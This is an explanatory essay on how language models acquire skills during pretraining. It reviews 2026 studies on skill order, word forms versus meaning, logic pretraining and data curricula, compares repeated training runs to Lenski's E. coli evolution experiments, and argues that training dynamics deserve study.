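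In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the "implicit curriculum hypothesis" that skills appear in a stable order in different models, and that combined skills appear after the skills they combine. They wrote 91 short tasks, such as copying a string or changing "run" to "running" or to "RUNNING". They tested models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on these tasks at about 20 checkpoints each. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy.

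They then ranked the tasks by this date for each model and compared the rankings. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to strings, word forms, translation, and a long tail of harder tasks.

The result depends on the definition of learning. When Liu and colleagues dated each skill to the point when a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation between models fell to 0.53, and one pair had a correlation of only 0.09. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a poor score early without being able to do the task. Their argument is reasonable, but the fixed threshold may inflate the agreement. All the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks automatically rank those tasks the same way.

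Combined skills also followed the expected order less consistently than the hypothesis predicts. They did so in 54 of 76 cases. In 19, the combined skill appeared before one of its parts, and in three, before both.

The families differ in data, size and details of architecture, so an order that holds across all of them can't depend heavily on any one of these factors. But with only one run per model, a correlation of 0.81 is hard to interpret. Changing the recipe has a real effect if ten seeds of one recipe agree at 0.95, but almost none if they agree at 0.82. Testing the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million weights on the same tasks would show how closely seeds agree.

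### Grammar before meaning?

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared when Pythia, OLMo and GPT-2 models learn word forms and word meanings. To test word forms, the researchers wrote 32 pairs of endings, each with one right and one wrong, such as "I love books." and "I love book." To trace meaning, they compared a word's internal vector at each checkpoint with its vector at the final one.

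In Pythia, the right word forms began to pull ahead by about 100 million tokens and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion. The vectors began to approach their final state well after 1 billion tokens and leveled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, which trains on far more text, the word forms leveled off at 10 to 100 billion tokens and the vectors at about 2 trillion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meaning.

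The evidence for the second half of this claim is weak. Every vector matches its final state at the last checkpoint by definition, so the measure partly tracks when the weights stop moving. Pythia's vectors level off about a third of the way through its 300 billion training tokens, and OLMo 3's about a third of the way through its 5.9 trillion. That would be expected if the timing depended on the training schedule, with its falling learning rate, rather than on how much text a model needs to learn meanings. Training the same recipe for two lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

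In the word-form results, models in all the families did badly at choosing "mine" to follow "This book is", probably because "is my" is so common in the training text. On one verb example, three of Stanford's five GPT-2 Small runs failed and two passed, which looks like an effect of chance because all five had the same recipe. Each of these results comes from a single sentence, and onsets for single prompts vary a lot between runs.

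### Changing the start or the order on purpose

A new seed gives only the kinds of starting weights and data order that random initialization and shuffling typically produce. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that every starting point or data order would lead to the same result.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a network of 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, replaced the weights tied to its vocabulary with random ones, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same web text from random weights. The logic-trained model reached 80% average accuracy on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text, and it finished at 87.4%, against 77.3% for the ordinary model.

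The text, objective and architecture were the same, so they don't determine by themselves when these skills develop. The final perplexities were almost identical, at 11.07 and 11.18, and so was accuracy on BLiMP. Runs with similar loss or grammar accuracy can therefore still differ greatly in other skills.

These results come from one run per condition. The team repeated the first 10 billion tokens with three seeds, but only to compare the models' layers. They also kept only tasks that at least one of the specially prepared models had learned, which excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned.

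*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) deliberately changed the order of the training data in models with 14 to 410 million weights. An order based on variation in verbs raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, but had no effect at 410 million weights. An order based on word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Most other grammar tests changed little. Random shuffles rarely produce orders this lopsided, so repeated runs would miss these effects.

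### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists faced the same problem earlier. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 500 million years old, and replaying it. He argued that the replay would produce very different animals and almost certainly no humans.

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began a small-scale replay of evolution with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The populations descend from nearly identical cells and live in the same liquid, with a little glucose as food. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population that it can later thaw and grow again.

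All twelve *E. coli* populations evolved to grow faster than their ancestor. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, after about 31,000 generations. Citrate had been in the liquid all along, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present. The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it easier to evolve.

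Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting the population from frozen samples of different ages. If one rare mutation were enough, samples of every age should have been equally likely to produce cells that could use citrate. Trillions of cells from the ancestor and from the first 15,000 generations produced none, while later samples produced them significantly more often. Evidently, some change by generation 20,000 had made this ability easier to evolve.

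The rarity of citrate use also depended on the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favored citrate use, and the ability evolved within 100 generations. An outcome can thus depend on chance under one recipe and be common under another.

Agreement among the twelve bacterial populations is as hard to interpret as agreement among training runs. All twelve lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. The loss made the cells grow slightly faster, but the mutation was also unusually common because the ancestor had a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes. The populations therefore agreed partly because they all inherited that piece of DNA.

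The parallel with language models is closest for restarts, because checkpoints serve the same purpose as frozen samples. Suppose one run learns to repeat a string and another never does. Researchers could continue the successful run several times from each of its earlier checkpoints, with a new data order each time, and measure the share of copies that learn the task. If that share jumps between two checkpoints, something that happened between them made the task more likely to be learned. Kwok and colleagues applied the same logic to copies of partly trained networks, but their from-scratch experiments used image classifiers.

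In other ways, the parallel fails:

- Mutations are random, and selection acts on them afterwards. Training calculates each update to reduce the loss, so it should find some solutions much more reliably.
- A bacterial population contains many variants that compete, whereas a run has only one set of weights at a time.
- Lenski's populations began almost identical, like runs with the same starting weights and different data orders. Most repeated runs of language models also start from different weights.
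- Training usually lowers the learning rate over time, which makes late changes harder. The bacteria have no such schedule.

A phase that appears in transformers, Mamba networks and LSTMs is better evidence of a cause in the text or the task than a phase that appears under ten seeds of one recipe. Similarly, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, from a common ancestor without such eyes. This is better evidence that the demands of seeing favor such eyes than agreement among twelve populations in identical flasks would be.

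### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behavior during training, instead of analyzing and patching the finished model. One of their examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

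They propose three signs of progress, in order of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model from its training setup, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing a recipe that reliably produces the desired result. Formulas based on model size and computing power already predict the loss well, but methods for predicting abilities, biases and safety are much less developed.

Biderman and colleagues argue that a useful theory of neural networks is possible despite their complexity and the randomness of training, which some researchers think rule one out. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes and succeed by making statistical predictions. The evidence from repeated runs supports this argument, but a theory might predict that 70% of a recipe's runs will follow a certain rule without predicting which ones. Checking even that prediction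 takes dozens of runs per recipe, and separating the causes in the table above takes another set of runs for each factor. At present this is practical mainly for small models, so researchers would also have to show that the theory's predictions hold for models too large to train repeatedly.
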